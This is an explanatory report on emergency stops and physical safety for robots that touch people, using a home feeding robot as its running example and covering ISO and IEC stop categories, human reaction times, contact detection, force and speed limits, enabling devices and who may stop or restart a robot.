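# Who Can Stop a Robot That Is Touching a Person: Emergency Stops, Safety Standards and AI Control

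## What it means to stop a robot, and who is expected to do it

Any robot that works near people needs a way to stop. A factory robot usually has a red button, backed by sensors that halt the arm when somebody comes too close, and the person at the button is a trained worker who can step away. Robots now also feed people, lift them and help them at home, where they may touch somebody who cannot step away and may not have a button. Most of the engineering terms for stopping a robot come from factories and still apply in these settings, but the assumption about who will press the button fits less well.

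*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a robot arm that a man with quadriplegia, paralysis of the arms and legs, used at home for ten meals over five days after a spinal cord injury. At a dinner with his caregiver beside him, he picks a bite on a web page, and the arm skewers it and moves the fork towards his mouth. Who can stop the arm?

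The user can stop the robot himself in two ways. He can press the emergency stop, an accessibility button within his reach that is designed for people with limited movement. The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) calls it the "kill button." He can also use the web page to pause the arm, send it back or redirect it. The robot can also stop on its own. Its controller abandons a movement towards the face if the fork meets more than 1 newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple. A monitoring program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and the button are still connected, and the arm stops if the program's "all clear" signal fails to arrive for half a second. The caregiver could presumably press the same button.

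Who is expected to stop a robot depends on the robot. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a home study in which people steered a wheeled, one-armed robot with electrical signals from their own muscles. The robot's built-in stop button was on its head, for the researcher or a caregiver to press rather than the person steering. At one point a steering error brought the arm and wrist against the torso of the person steering. It caused no injury, and the robot also had limits on motor current that stop a joint when it meets too much resistance.

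### Emergency, protective and normal stops

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) distinguishes three kinds of stop, each with its own clause in *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-1.

A person triggers an emergency stop with a single deliberate action to end or avert danger. The stop overrides every other command and stays in force until somebody resets it.

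A sensor or a safety function usually triggers a protective stop, so nobody has to notice anything first. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* describes a typical case in which a sensor detects a person and signals a safety input on the controller, which then stops the arm.

A normal stop is the everyday command that ends or pauses the work when nothing is wrong.

At the dinner table, the button is the emergency stop, the force limit and the monitoring program serve as the protective stop, and the pause on the web page is a normal stop. The button and the pause depend on different equipment, although they may seem interchangeable to the man eating. Nanavati and colleagues worked with a user to list what can go wrong during a meal, including a failure of the local network, a failure of the device that runs the web page, and a failure of voice control in a noisy room. Any of these can disable the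 pause, so it is good enough when the man wants to finish a conversation before the next bite but too unreliable for an emergency.

### Stop categories: what the motors and brakes do

The kind of stop depends on who or what starts it and why. Engineers separately classify what then happens to the power, using the stop categories of IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. On most robot arms, springs clamp the joint brakes shut and electricity holds them open, so the brake engages when a joint loses power.

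| Stop category | While the robot is slowing | Once it stands still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once and the brakes do the stopping | Power is off and the brakes hold |
| 1 | The motors keep power and slow the arm | Power goes off and the brakes hold |
| 2 | The motors keep power and slow the arm | Power stays on and the motors hold the position |

A category 0 stop relies least on the control system, but it is an uncontrolled stop. On the arms described in Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path. A machine without strong brakes may coast, so Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the zone until it has stopped. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path while it slows, and then loses power. On one ABB controller, the power goes off after about a second, according to the company's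 *Product manual*.

When a robot is holding a fork near a person's mouth, neither category of stop is obviously right. A category 0 stop may make the fork swerve, while a category 1 stop keeps it on its path toward the mouth as it slows down. This matters less if the arm is light and moving slowly, because it will travel very little either way.

A category 1 stop also needs a controller that still works well enough to do the braking, so makers keep category 0 as a fallback. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* says that the emergency stop button triggers a category 1 stop, and that the robot switches to category 0 for most faults it detects in that function.

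### The rules for an emergency stop

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the general design rules for emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode. Only stop categories 0 and 1 qualify, so an emergency stop always ends with the motors off. By default, it covers the whole machine.

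Once somebody has pressed the button, the stop latches, which means it stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, normally by releasing the same device. Until then, no start command may have any effect on whatever has stopped. The reset must not restart the machine, only allow it to be started again.

Two further rules get less attention but matter more when a robot is touching someone. First, the stop must end the dangerous movement without creating new hazards or requiring further action from anyone. Second, the designer must ensure that the person pressing the button does not need to consider the effects first. The second rule is sensible because people in an emergency have no time to work out how the robot will stop. It makes the designer solely responsible for a safe stop, which is very hard to achieve with some robots, such as a humanoid that falls over when its power is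 cut.

The ISO standard does not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It allows a stop to trigger other actions, such as reversing a movement, but gives no rules for them. A standard written for a particular type of machine takes precedence wherever the two differ.

Neither ISO 13850 nor IEC 60204-1 has a published successor yet. ISO 13850:2015 began its periodic review in October 2025. In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 90.60, which means the review had closed but no decision to revise or confirm the standard had been recorded, and there was no project to replace it. In July, IEC (2026) was still selling the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1 with its 2021 amendment. A seventh edition is in preparation. It completed the committee draft stage in February 2026, and IEC had scheduled the next draft for 30 November. A new edition of either standard may not affect robot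 makers for some time, because ISO's industrial robot standard cites both by date, and a dated reference applies only to the edition it names.

### Why the button comes last

ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk, ranks the emergency stop low among safety measures, even though it overrides everything else. Under the standard, a designer should first remove the hazard or reduce it, for example by using a weaker motor or a rounded edge. The designer then adds safeguards such as guards and sensors for the remaining hazards, and warns and instructs the user about whatever risk is left. The emergency stop is a complementary protective measure, meaning that it supplements the safeguards, and ISO forbids designers to use it as a substitute for them.

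OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, advises in its technical manual that when the initial risk of a task is medium or higher, employers should reduce it primarily through safe design or safeguarding rather than complementary measures and instructions.

To use an emergency stop button, somebody has to see the danger, understand it, reach the button and press it, and by then the danger has already begun. A force limit works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

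Physical contact complicates the ranking of safeguards. A factory can put a fence around a robot, but a feeding robot has to bring the fork to a person's mouth. This rules out a large group of safeguards, those that keep people and machines apart, for the most important part of the task. Safety then depends more on the arm's design and force limits, and probably more on the emergency stop button too, even though the button's formal rank doesn't change.

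The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 still applies, but it is under revision, and the work has been slow. A second draft failed its vote. *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, reports that the working group is still stuck on "tolerable risk", a term common in international standards that the EU's new machinery regulation does not recognise. A further draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), was open for comment until 14 September.

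Safeguards and stops can also fail, so engineers grade their reliability with a performance level from a to e, based largely on the estimated chance of a dangerous failure per hour. At level d, that chance must be below one in a million. Techman Robot rates its emergency stop button at level d. OSHA describes a method for finding the level a task requires, based on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and how well they could sense the danger and get out of its way. A person who cannot move cannot get out of the way, so by the same logic a feeding robot would need more reliable safety functions than a similar arm beside a factory worker. The button at the dinner table plugs into a laptop through an audio socket. This setup is cheap and adaptable, and the monitoring program detects if the plug comes out. But a stop signal that passes through an ordinary laptop would have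 trouble meeting level d, and even a button with a higher rating would not help a person who cannot reach it.

### Four roles

So far this report has used "the user" to mean several people. The operator is the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot. The beneficiary is the person the robot serves. A bystander is nearby but has no part in the task. A remote supervisor watches from another location and may take over from there.

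The man at dinner is both operator and beneficiary, and his caregiver is a bystander. If she takes the tablet and chooses the bites for him, she becomes the operator and he is only the beneficiary, although the robot is still feeding him. If the emergency stop moves with the tablet, he loses it, possibly without anyone having decided that he should.

The person in contact with the robot can be any of the first three. A bystander becomes the person in contact as soon as the arm brushes against her. The remote supervisor is the exception, because the robot cannot touch someone in another building, so the supervisor never feels the contact that the stop is meant to end.

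Factory rules can mostly omit these distinctions. ISO 10218-1 is written for workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults, all of whom it treats as operators. It does not apply to healthcare robots, aids for physically impaired people, consumer products or machines that lift or carry people. Even so, OSHA reminds people who assess factory robots that bystanders and passers-by may be present.

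### Four powers

"Who can stop it?" is also an incomplete question, because stopping is only one of four things that somebody may need to do.

To *stop* a robot is to end its movement. This requires no judgement about what comes next, and letting many people do it causes little harm, provided the stop itself is safe.

*To release* is to free a person whom the robot is holding or pinning. A stop does not do this, and it may keep the person trapped if the brakes clamp while a gripper is around their wrist. ISO treats the release of trapped people as a separate protective function, which the emergency stop must not impair. The industrial robot standard likewise has a clause on moving the arm without drive power, separate from its clauses on stopping. At the dinner table, the gentlest release is probably for the arm to draw the fork back, but that takes power, and the arm is not permitted to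 move after an emergency stop.

*To reset* is to release the latched stop, which does require judgement. Techman Robot instructs the user to wait until the robot has stopped moving and then confirm that no hazardous conditions remain before releasing the button. Somebody looking at the arm and the person can do that, but a supervisor with a single camera view may be unable to. The person in contact may know better than either whether something still hurts.

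*To restart* is to give the command that sets the robot moving again. Safety engineers want few people to be able to do this. Under the rule that OSHA calls single point of control, when one control station controls the robot's motion, no other source can start or override that motion. Otherwise a colleague at a second panel could start an arm while somebody is leaning over it. The rule restricts who can command motion, and it gives no reason to keep a stop button from anybody.

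When Nanavati and colleagues compared feeding robots, they found two earlier wheelchair-mounted research systems that let the user stop the arm but not restart it. Their own robot lets the user do both. Preventing the user from restarting the arm is a cautious way to avoid injury, but it means that pressing the button ends the meal until somebody comes to help. A hungry person who knows this may put up with a badly placed fork.

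## Why a hand-pressed stop comes too late for the first impact

Suppose the man at dinner has a perfectly working button within reach, and he presses it when he sees the fork coming in at the wrong angle. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, lists five delays between the first wrong movement and the arm stopping, three of them human. A person has to perceive the movement, decide what to do and move a hand to the button, and then the controller has to react and the brakes have to stop the arm. Etherton worked at NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, and was thinking of technicians who program a robot while standing within its reach. Even a slow arm could crush one of them against a fixed object.

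### How long people take to press

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the human part into the same three steps. Perception usually takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and longer if the arm is hard to see or the person is busy. For the hand movement they use Fitts' law, a formula from psychology in which a reach takes longer when the target is smaller or farther away:

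T = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance to the button, S is its size, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a button 4 cm wide and 40 cm from the hand, the formula gives 0.24 to 0.41 seconds for the reach alone.

They also had nine men aged 20 to 60 watch a robot arm move back and forth to a target and hit a palm button if it went too far. Each trial had 20 to 30 movements, three of which overran. The men took about 400 milliseconds to react when the arm moved at 15 cm per second, 310 at 25 cm per second and 250 at 45 cm per second. They reacted sooner at higher speeds because the overrun was easier to see, but the arm still travelled farther before they stopped it, averaging 10.9 cm at the fastest speed and 6 cm at the slowest.

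Those times are close to the best possible, since the men had practised and were watching for this fault. An earlier Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, which Helander and colleagues describe, came closer to a real surprise. People pressed a button to raise the robot, and it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop, but the times varied so much that two standard deviations above the average was 1.42 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 14 cm per second, the speed Japan's industrial safety association recommended, covers about 20 cm, which is roughly how close a programmer's face might be. The American and international standards used 25 cm per second, which Helander and colleagues call arbitrary. At that speed, the arm would cover more than 35 cm.

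A better stop button saves little time. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, gave twelve young men a mock-up of the hand-held control that robot programmers use and tested two sizes of stop button in ten positions. Average reach times ranged from 0.110 to 0.169 seconds, measured from when the man's fingers left a touch pad. By then he had already noticed the fault and decided to act. The best button saved about 0.06 seconds over the worst, which is little compared with the half-second that Sugimoto's participants needed in total.

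Other conditions make people slower. *A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested nine people and found that the robot arm overran farther when their task was more demanding, the light was dim, or the movement began at the edge of their view. It recommended a speed limit of 17 cm per second for robots without an enabling device, a hand-held switch that stops the robot when released. NIOSH's *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) adds that a busy technician may not notice the unexpected movement at all.

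Most of these participants were young or middle-aged men with full use of their hands, while many of the people care robots serve are old. Age probably matters a good deal. MIT's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* reports that drivers needed about 390 to 600 milliseconds to detect and react to a hazard after a single glance at the road, and that younger drivers detected hazards nearly twice as fast as older ones, though driving is a different task from stopping a robot.

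### Why people hesitate

The participants in the laboratory tests knew what counted as a fault. In ordinary use, deciding whether to press the button can take much longer than reaching for it. Helander and colleagues model this decision with signal detection theory, in which a person who is uncertain risks either missing a dangerous movement or stopping a harmless one. If there is a reason not to stop, such as a manager who wants the production line to keep moving, people wait for stronger evidence before they press.

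In *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025), 33 people were asked to give a two-armed robot simple instructions and to say "stop" if it did the wrong thing. In half of the trials, the robot's screen eyes showed a reflection of the object or plate it was about to go for, so participants could see a mistake coming. People interrupted earlier with the reflections, but most who seemed to have noticed the wrong target still waited until the arm moved. When the robot went for the wrong object, the average "stop" came 5.09 seconds after the action had begun. This is longer than their reaction time, because the clock started before there was anything wrong to see. Even after someone said "stop", the arm did not freeze, because the robot first put down whatever it was holding.

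Outside the laboratory, other things compete for a person's attention. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the coffee capsule. The 49 participants reacted to the errors, but also to one another, their phones and their surroundings. Someone laughed at about a third of the errors. No one was in danger or had a reason to hurry, so these reactions are a poor guide to emergencies, but they suggest that a person can notice a robot's mistake without treating it as urgent.

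A person can hesitate even with a hand on the button. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers moved with robot arms while a second person held each dancer's stop button. In one recorded incident, a dancer drew both arms in, perhaps to fend off the robot, and glanced at the button operator. The operator, who had been watching intently throughout, pressed the button about nine seconds later, when the end of the robot arm came close to the dancer's thigh. Afterwards she said she had been unsure whether the press had worked and had worried about ending the dance while her partner was having a great time.

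One second is therefore a reasonable planning figure for how long an alert person who expects trouble takes to press the stop after a surprise, but somebody in the middle of dinner will probably take longer.

### From the press to a standstill

After someone presses the button, the signal has to reach the controller and the arm has to slow to a stop. In the lecture slides *Humanoid robots*, Hoffmann (2024) stresses that an arm's stopping time varies with its posture, speed, tool and load. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* therefore provides graphs for different speeds, weights and degrees of arm extension instead of a single number.

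Cutting the power is not always the quickest way to stop a robot arm. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) assumed a stopping time of 400 milliseconds for an arm that loses power immediately. The measured stop took less time when the controller instead kept the power on and held the arm in its last position.

This example uses illustrative round numbers that do not describe any particular robot. An arm moves at 250 mm per second, the slow speed in the industrial standards, and brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds. Its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so it travels 0.5 × 250 × 0.3 = 37.5 mm before stopping.

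| Stage | A person presses the button | Contact triggers the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stop signal | 1.0 s, 250 mm | 0.02 s, 5 mm |
| Signal delay | 0.05 s, 12.5 mm | Included in the 0.02 s |
| Braking | 0.3 s, 37.5 mm | 0.3 s, 37.5 mm |
| Total distance | 300 mm | About 42 mm |

If a robot arm malfunctions while moving at 250 mm per second, five-sixths of the distance it travels before stopping is covered before a person presses the emergency stop button. Brakes twice as good would shorten that distance by less than 20 mm. If the malfunction happens when the arm is holding a fork 20 cm from someone's face, the fork can reach the face in 0.8 seconds, before anyone has pressed the button.

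### How a robot detects contact

A robot that detects contact itself can signal a stop within a few hundredths of a second, because no person has to notice the contact first. Engineers have several ways to detect contact, which differ in cost and in which contacts they miss.

The cheapest uses equipment that the robot already has. The current in each motor indicates how hard it is pushing. A mathematical model of the arm gives the push that the measured movement ought to need, and a gap between the two suggests that the arm has hit something. A common version of this method is the momentum observer, which estimates the outside force with a slight lag. If a steady force F suddenly appears, the estimate after t seconds is

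F × (1 − e^(−Kt))

where K is a setting that the engineer chooses. Take K as 50 per second and let the alarm go off at 20 newtons. A sudden force of 100 newtons then sets off the alarm after about 4 milliseconds, while a force of 25 newtons takes about 32. Hard knocks register sooner than gentle ones, which is the right way round.

Raising K shortens the lag but also amplifies measurement noise, so the robot stops for contacts that never happened. Lowering K reduces false alarms, but the robot detects real contacts later or misses them. In *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors*, Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this trade-off by adding one cheap, consumer-grade motion sensor to a parallel robot, in which several linked legs move one platform. The robot detected collisions and clamping within 3 to 39 milliseconds, in up to half the time that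 a momentum observer needed. An ordinary arm would need more sensors for the same method, typically one on each segment.

Joint torque sensors measure the load at each joint more directly, so friction in the motor and gears interferes less with the measurement. In *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Škerlj and Haddadin (2026) used a torque-controlled arm whose software checks for excessive force a thousand times a second. Once the software detects a hazard, it can switch the arm to a different behaviour in less than 0.1 milliseconds.

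Pressure-sensitive skin detects touch only on the parts of the robot that it covers. *Stretchable, Flexible, Scalable Smart Skin Sensors for Robotic Position and Force Estimation* describes a skin wired into a robot's emergency stop circuit so that any force above zero triggered an emergency stop. The researchers ran the robot into an artificial finger 20 times, at only 3 mm per second, and then into a person's arm 20 times. With the skin in *Implementation of a Sponge-Based Flexible Electronic Skin for Safe Human–Robot Interaction*, the arm slowed when the pressure reading passed 1 newton and stopped when it passed 5.

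A single threshold for every situation causes unnecessary stops, because a touch that matters at high speed may be harmless when the arm is moving slowly. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) compared a uniform threshold with thresholds that varied with the speed or effective mass of the touched part. The robot took longest to finish its task with the uniform threshold. The slowest reaction in any mode was 0.29 seconds, but contacts that took more than 0.2 seconds to trigger a reaction had an average estimated force of only 60 newtons. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the robot ran into hanging 5.6 kg buckets that stood in for human arms, and its software decided each time whether to stop for a second or carry on.

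This problem is harder for care robots because they are supposed to touch people. A robot that made an emergency stop whenever its skin sensed contact could never wash somebody's back. The software has to distinguish wanted from unwanted touch, and force alone may not be enough to do that.

### The first peak and the force that stays

Even perfect detection cannot prevent the first impact. According to Škerlj and Haddadin, the opening phase of an impact lasts 10 to 20 milliseconds. During that time, the force depends on the speed, weight and springiness of the arm and of the body part it hits, and no controller can react fast enough to lower the peak force. In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues list measures that do help, nearly all of which must be in place before contact: a slower approach, a lighter arm, a soft cover, or some give in the joints.

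How long the contact lasts depends on whether the body part can move away. If a robot knocks a hand that is free in the air, the hand recoils and the contact ends quickly. Engineers call this transient contact. If the robot presses the hand against a table, the hand is trapped and the force lasts until the robot backs off or gives way. This is called quasi-static contact, or clamping.

The 42 mm in the earlier calculation may be tolerable for a free hand, which can travel with the arm, but it is far too much for a hand against a table. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, models the hand as a spring with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and sets a quasi-static limit of 140 newtons. If the arm keeps moving at 250 mm per second, it reaches that limit after less than 2 mm, or about 7 milliseconds. After 20 milliseconds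 it has moved 5 mm, and the spring model gives 375 newtons. A real hand is not a perfect spring, and a real arm would slow down as it met resistance. But by then the stop signal has only just been sent, and the arm will travel farther as it brakes. If the motors keep following the planned path during braking, they will push the arm farther into the hand.

So the robot also needs a limit on how hard it can push, whether or not anyone has pressed the stop. Power and force limiting sets this limit. Designers can use weak motors, cap the torque at each joint, or program the arm to yield when something pushes back.

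The force that continues after the first impact deserves at least as much attention as the impact itself. According to Vorndamme and colleagues, most real injuries from robots, and especially deaths, come from this later phase, when the arm goes on pressing into the body. Rapid stops became the standard response because they keep that force from growing, but a stopped arm may still hold a person against a wall as firmly as it did when it stopped. In the Technical University of Munich tests described in *IROS2022 collision experiment data*, contact generally ended within 250 milliseconds for every reaction the researchers tried except those that simply stopped the arm. *SafePR* (2025) reports 72 collision and clamping tests on a parallel robot that moved away from the contact, taking up to 300 milliseconds to detect and remove a clamping contact.

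### How fast the arm may move

Because nothing can reduce the first peak once contact has begun, ISO/TS 15066 works backwards from the permitted force to a permitted speed. It treats the collision as two masses meeting through a spring. The spring is the soft tissue, with stiffness k. The masses are the effective mass of the body part, m_H, and that of the robot, m_R, which the specification estimates as half the arm's moving mass plus its load. The two combine into a single reduced mass:

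μ = (1/m_H + 1/m_R)^-1

At the worst moment, all the energy of their relative motion has gone into squeezing the spring, so ½μv² = F²/(2k). Solving for the speed gives

v = F/√(μk)

Take a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg. For the hand, the specification uses a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass is then 0.566 kg. The force limit for transient contact is twice the quasi-static one, which makes it 280 newtons, the figure that *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* also uses. The permitted speed is

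v = 280/√(0.566 × 75,000) ≈ 1.36 metres per second

That is more than five times the slow speed in the industrial standards. The hand is so light that the robot pushes it away before much force builds up, and a heavier robot would hardly change the result.

Against a table, the same hand cannot move, so its effective mass is in practice that of the table. If m_H is taken as infinite, μ is the robot's full 10 kg, and the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons roughly implies a maximum speed of about 160 mm per second. Even this assumes that the motors stop pushing at the first touch. Under the same assumption, an arm moving at 250 mm per second would reach a peak of about 217 newtons, well over the limit, so the position of the table can matter more than the quality of the robot's sensors.

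ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force, because 100 newtons does more harm to skin when it comes from the corner of a gripper than from a padded forearm. For a fork, the pressure limit would be much stricter than the force limit.

### Whose pain the limits are based on

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is ISO 10218-2, the second part of the industrial robot standard, and now includes most of ISO/TS 15066. The limits for quasi-static and transient contact are in its Annex M. The annex is informative, meaning it gives guidance and not requirements, although the standard has separate clauses on power and force limiting and on verifying the biomechanical limits. The calculations above use the 2016 values, so a designer working to the current standard should take the limits from Annex M.

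The limits represent a narrow group of people. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from a University of Mainz study that measured when pain began in 100 healthy adults, and the force limits come from a review of earlier research. ISO restricts this part of the standard, like the first part, to working adults, so it doesn't cover children. Frail workers are included, but data from healthy volunteers are a poor basis for judging what thin skin or brittle bones can withstand.

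Pain is also an awkward measure for some people who use care robots. Someone with a spinal cord injury may have no feeling in a hand, and so no pain threshold there, although the hand can still bruise or break. They may also not know that the robot has trapped their hand, and so may not press a stop button.

ISO/TS 15066 also tells designers to prevent contact with the face wherever reasonably practicable, but a feeding robot cannot avoid it. The robot at the dinner table ends its movement when the force reaches 1 newton, far below any of the industrial limits. That seems a more sensible starting point for a fork than limits based on what factory workers can tolerate.

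### What the button is still for

Force limits and contact detection deal with the first impact, and people can use the stop button for slower kinds of harm, where a delay of a second or two matters much less.

Steady pressure can hurt someone while staying below every threshold. A robot arm may press on somebody's shoulder with 20 newtons, which no sensor set for collisions would treat as a fault. That may be harmless for a minute and painful after ten, or painful at once if the shoulder is already sore. A washing robot that keeps rubbing one patch of skin may also stay within its limits on every stroke while the skin gets worse. Software could count the strokes or time the pressure, but it would still need a limit based on how much this particular person can bear.

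Some errors involve no unusual force. When the coffee robot forgot the capsule, its arm did not hit anything. A feeding robot may also be moving exactly as programmed when it offers soup that is too hot or brings the next bite before the person has swallowed the last. Somebody has to understand the meal to see that the robot should stop.

A person can also press the stop before contact, which a contact sensor cannot do. The operator in the dance workshop did this when the arm neared her partner's thigh. She had to judge from the outside what the dancer may already have known, as the dancer had drawn in both arms several seconds earlier.

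## Who is given a stop device in a factory: ISO 10218

Two companies usually share the work of putting a robot into a factory. One makes the arm and its controller. The other, the integrator, fixes the arm in place, adds the gripper and conveyors, writes the program and decides where people will stand. ISO 10218 has a part for each. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* sets requirements for the robot's maker and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) sets requirements for the integrator and covers the finished application, meaning the robot together with its tool, its program and the things it handles.

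The maker therefore has to supply the stop functions and put the right switches on the robot's own controls. The integrator decides where any further buttons go and which machines each one stops. If a worker beside the arm has no button within reach, the integrator's layout is usually the reason.

### Where the emergency stops go

The main rule is that anything that can start the robot must also be able to stop it. *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (Nelson Shea, 2022) gives the details from the final draft, before ISO settled the published wording. Any portable control station that can set the robot moving must have an emergency stop and a three-position enabling device. This applies to the teach pendant, the hand-held unit programmers use, and to a phone or tablet that does the same job. A fixed control station that can start motion also needs an emergency stop, and the station must stand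 outside the area in which the application moves. A screen that only shows information needs neither an emergency stop nor an enabling device.

If the man at dinner were directing a factory robot, his tablet would need both devices.

The rule does less for people who work beside the arm without controlling it, such as somebody who loads parts by hand while the program runs. For them, ISO 13850 leaves it to the risk assessment where to put further buttons, for example at entrances or loading areas.

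A person who shares a workspace with a robot does not necessarily get a stop button within reach. ISO/TS 15066, most of which is now in Part 2, required that the person have either a clear way out or a way to stop the robot with a single action, such as pressing an emergency stop, using an enabling device or, on some robots, pushing against the arm. This choice makes sense for a worker who can step back from the bench, but a clear way out doesn't help once the arm has pinned the worker's hand, and the nearest button may be on the far side of the robot.

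Part 2 also covers the emergency stop's span of control, the set of machines that one device stops. The default in ISO 13850 is the whole machine, but a robot cell may contain several robots, a conveyor and a press. The integrator may divide such a cell into smaller spans if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. People must then be able to tell from the button what it stops, and stopping one span must not increase the danger in another.

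Smaller spans make it possible to press the wrong button. Suppose two robots work on opposite sides of a car door, each with its own button, and one of them traps a technician's sleeve. The nearest button may stop only the other robot. A single span covering both robots would lose some production time, but nobody would have to read a label to find the right button in an emergency.

According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an emergency stop must end all hazardous functions, while a protective stop must end only those that the protective device is meant to control. For example, a light curtain in front of the robot may stop the arm but leave the conveyor behind it running.

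### The three-position enabling device

A programmer often has to stand next to the arm to teach it a position, inside the fence that normally keeps people out. The enabling device partly makes up for the missing fence. It is usually a spring-loaded switch on the back or side of the pendant, and the programmer uses it like this:

1. The programmer puts the robot in manual mode, which normally limits it to 250 mm per second, and goes in with the pendant.
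2. A light squeeze brings the switch to its middle position. This permits motion, but nothing moves yet.
3. While holding the switch there, the programmer presses a separate key to move the arm.
4. If the programmer lets go, the spring opens the switch and the robot makes a protective stop.
5. If the programmer squeezes hard, the switch goes past the middle and opens again, with the same result.
6. As the hand relaxes after a hard squeeze, the switch passes back through the middle without turning on. The programmer has to release it completely before trying again.

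The switch has a third position because frightened people react in opposite ways. Someone who stumbles, faints or jumps back will probably let go, but someone who is in pain or has just been caught by the arm may clench the hand. A two-position switch, which permits motion while it is held down, would stop the robot in the first case but keep it moving in the second. The last step prevents the robot from being allowed to move again as the clenched hand loosens.

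The programmer's hand is already on the switch, so no time is lost reaching for a button. The programmer still needs time to notice the trouble, unless a startle reflex moves the hand first. The bigger difference from an emergency stop is that an enabling device stops the robot without a deliberate action if the programmer drops the pendant, whereas a robot with only a button keeps moving until somebody presses it.

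According to Nelson Shea, the draft of Part 1 requires an enabling device on every teach pendant unless the robot is in Class I, a group of very weak robots. But the device is used in manual mode. When the program runs by itself, nobody is holding the device, and a worker in the same space depends on sensors, force limits and whatever stop button is nearby.

Several people may need to go in together, such as when an experienced technician trains a new one. The previous edition of Part 2 (ISO, 2011) included an annex on operating more than one enabling device. Under the 2011 rules, the robot could move only while everyone with a device held it in the middle position, so any of them could stop the robot by letting go. Someone who went in without a device could not stop the robot this way.

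The enabling device is also used in hand-guided control, in which a worker steers the robot's arm by hand, for example to move a heavy part into place. According to The Robot Report, the worker controls the shared part of the task, and the robot carries out an automated part after the worker presses a hold-to-run button. A hold-to-run control keeps a machine moving only while somebody holds it. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required hand-guiding equipment to be close to the tool and to have both an emergency stop and an enabling device. The draft of the new edition lists a hold-to-run control among the safety functions for any robot with hand guiding.

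An ordinary hold-to-run button stops the robot when the worker lets go but not when the worker squeezes harder. An enabling device in the handle stops it in both cases, which is useful because a worker may well grip the handle tighter when a heavy arm pulls them off balance. Hand guiding with such a handle is probably the best arrangement in factory practice for a person in contact with a robot, since the person can stop the robot with the same hand that is touching it.

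### Many people may stop it, but only one station may start it

A robot cell can have a dozen emergency stop buttons, and anyone who sees a danger may press any of them. KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, reports in *Revision of EN ISO 10218* that only one control station may be active at a time. This single point of control rule limits where the robot can be started from but leaves every emergency stop working.

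Letting so many people stop the robot makes sense only if stopping it is harmless, as it usually is with an arm bolted to the floor and holding a piece of metal.

A single point of control matters most when somebody is working close to the robot. A robot is under local control when its commands come from a station at the robot or its cell, and under remote control when they come from somewhere else, such as the production line's computer. Nelson Shea explains that Part 2 requires a single point of control whenever the robot or its cell is under local control, and that the system may accept only one source of control at a time. A start signal from the line's computer should therefore have no effect while a technician has local control.

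The technician needs a way to keep the robot out of automatic mode. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a mode selector that locks in each position, for example with a removable key. A technician who takes the key can work beside the arm without worrying that a colleague will switch it back to automatic. An access code can replace the key, although a colleague may know the code too.

Somebody who breaks into the control system could bypass all of this. The 2025 edition therefore requires a cybersecurity assessment, and if it finds a threat to safety, the integrator must keep unauthorised people out of the controls.

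Two interlocks prevent accidental starts. A start interlock keeps the robot from moving automatically when someone switches the power on or when power returns after a cut. A restart interlock keeps it from moving again automatically once the reason for a stop is gone. For example, the arm must not start moving again just because a worker has stepped out of a light curtain.

To restart a robot after an emergency stop, someone releases the latched button and then uses a reset control to confirm that the area is clear. The reset doesn't move the robot, but it allows the robot to accept a start command, which has to come from the station in control. ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related control systems, requires the reset control to be outside the danger zone and to have a good view of it, so that the person resetting the robot is out of its path and can see the area.

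That works well for a fenced cell, which is safe to restart when it is empty. It works less well in a shared workspace, where people may legitimately be standing next to the arm at the moment of reset. The person at the reset control then has to judge whether they are ready for the arm to move, as well as whether they are in the way. Seeing them clearly is not enough to tell whether they are ready, and asking them is probably the only reliable method.

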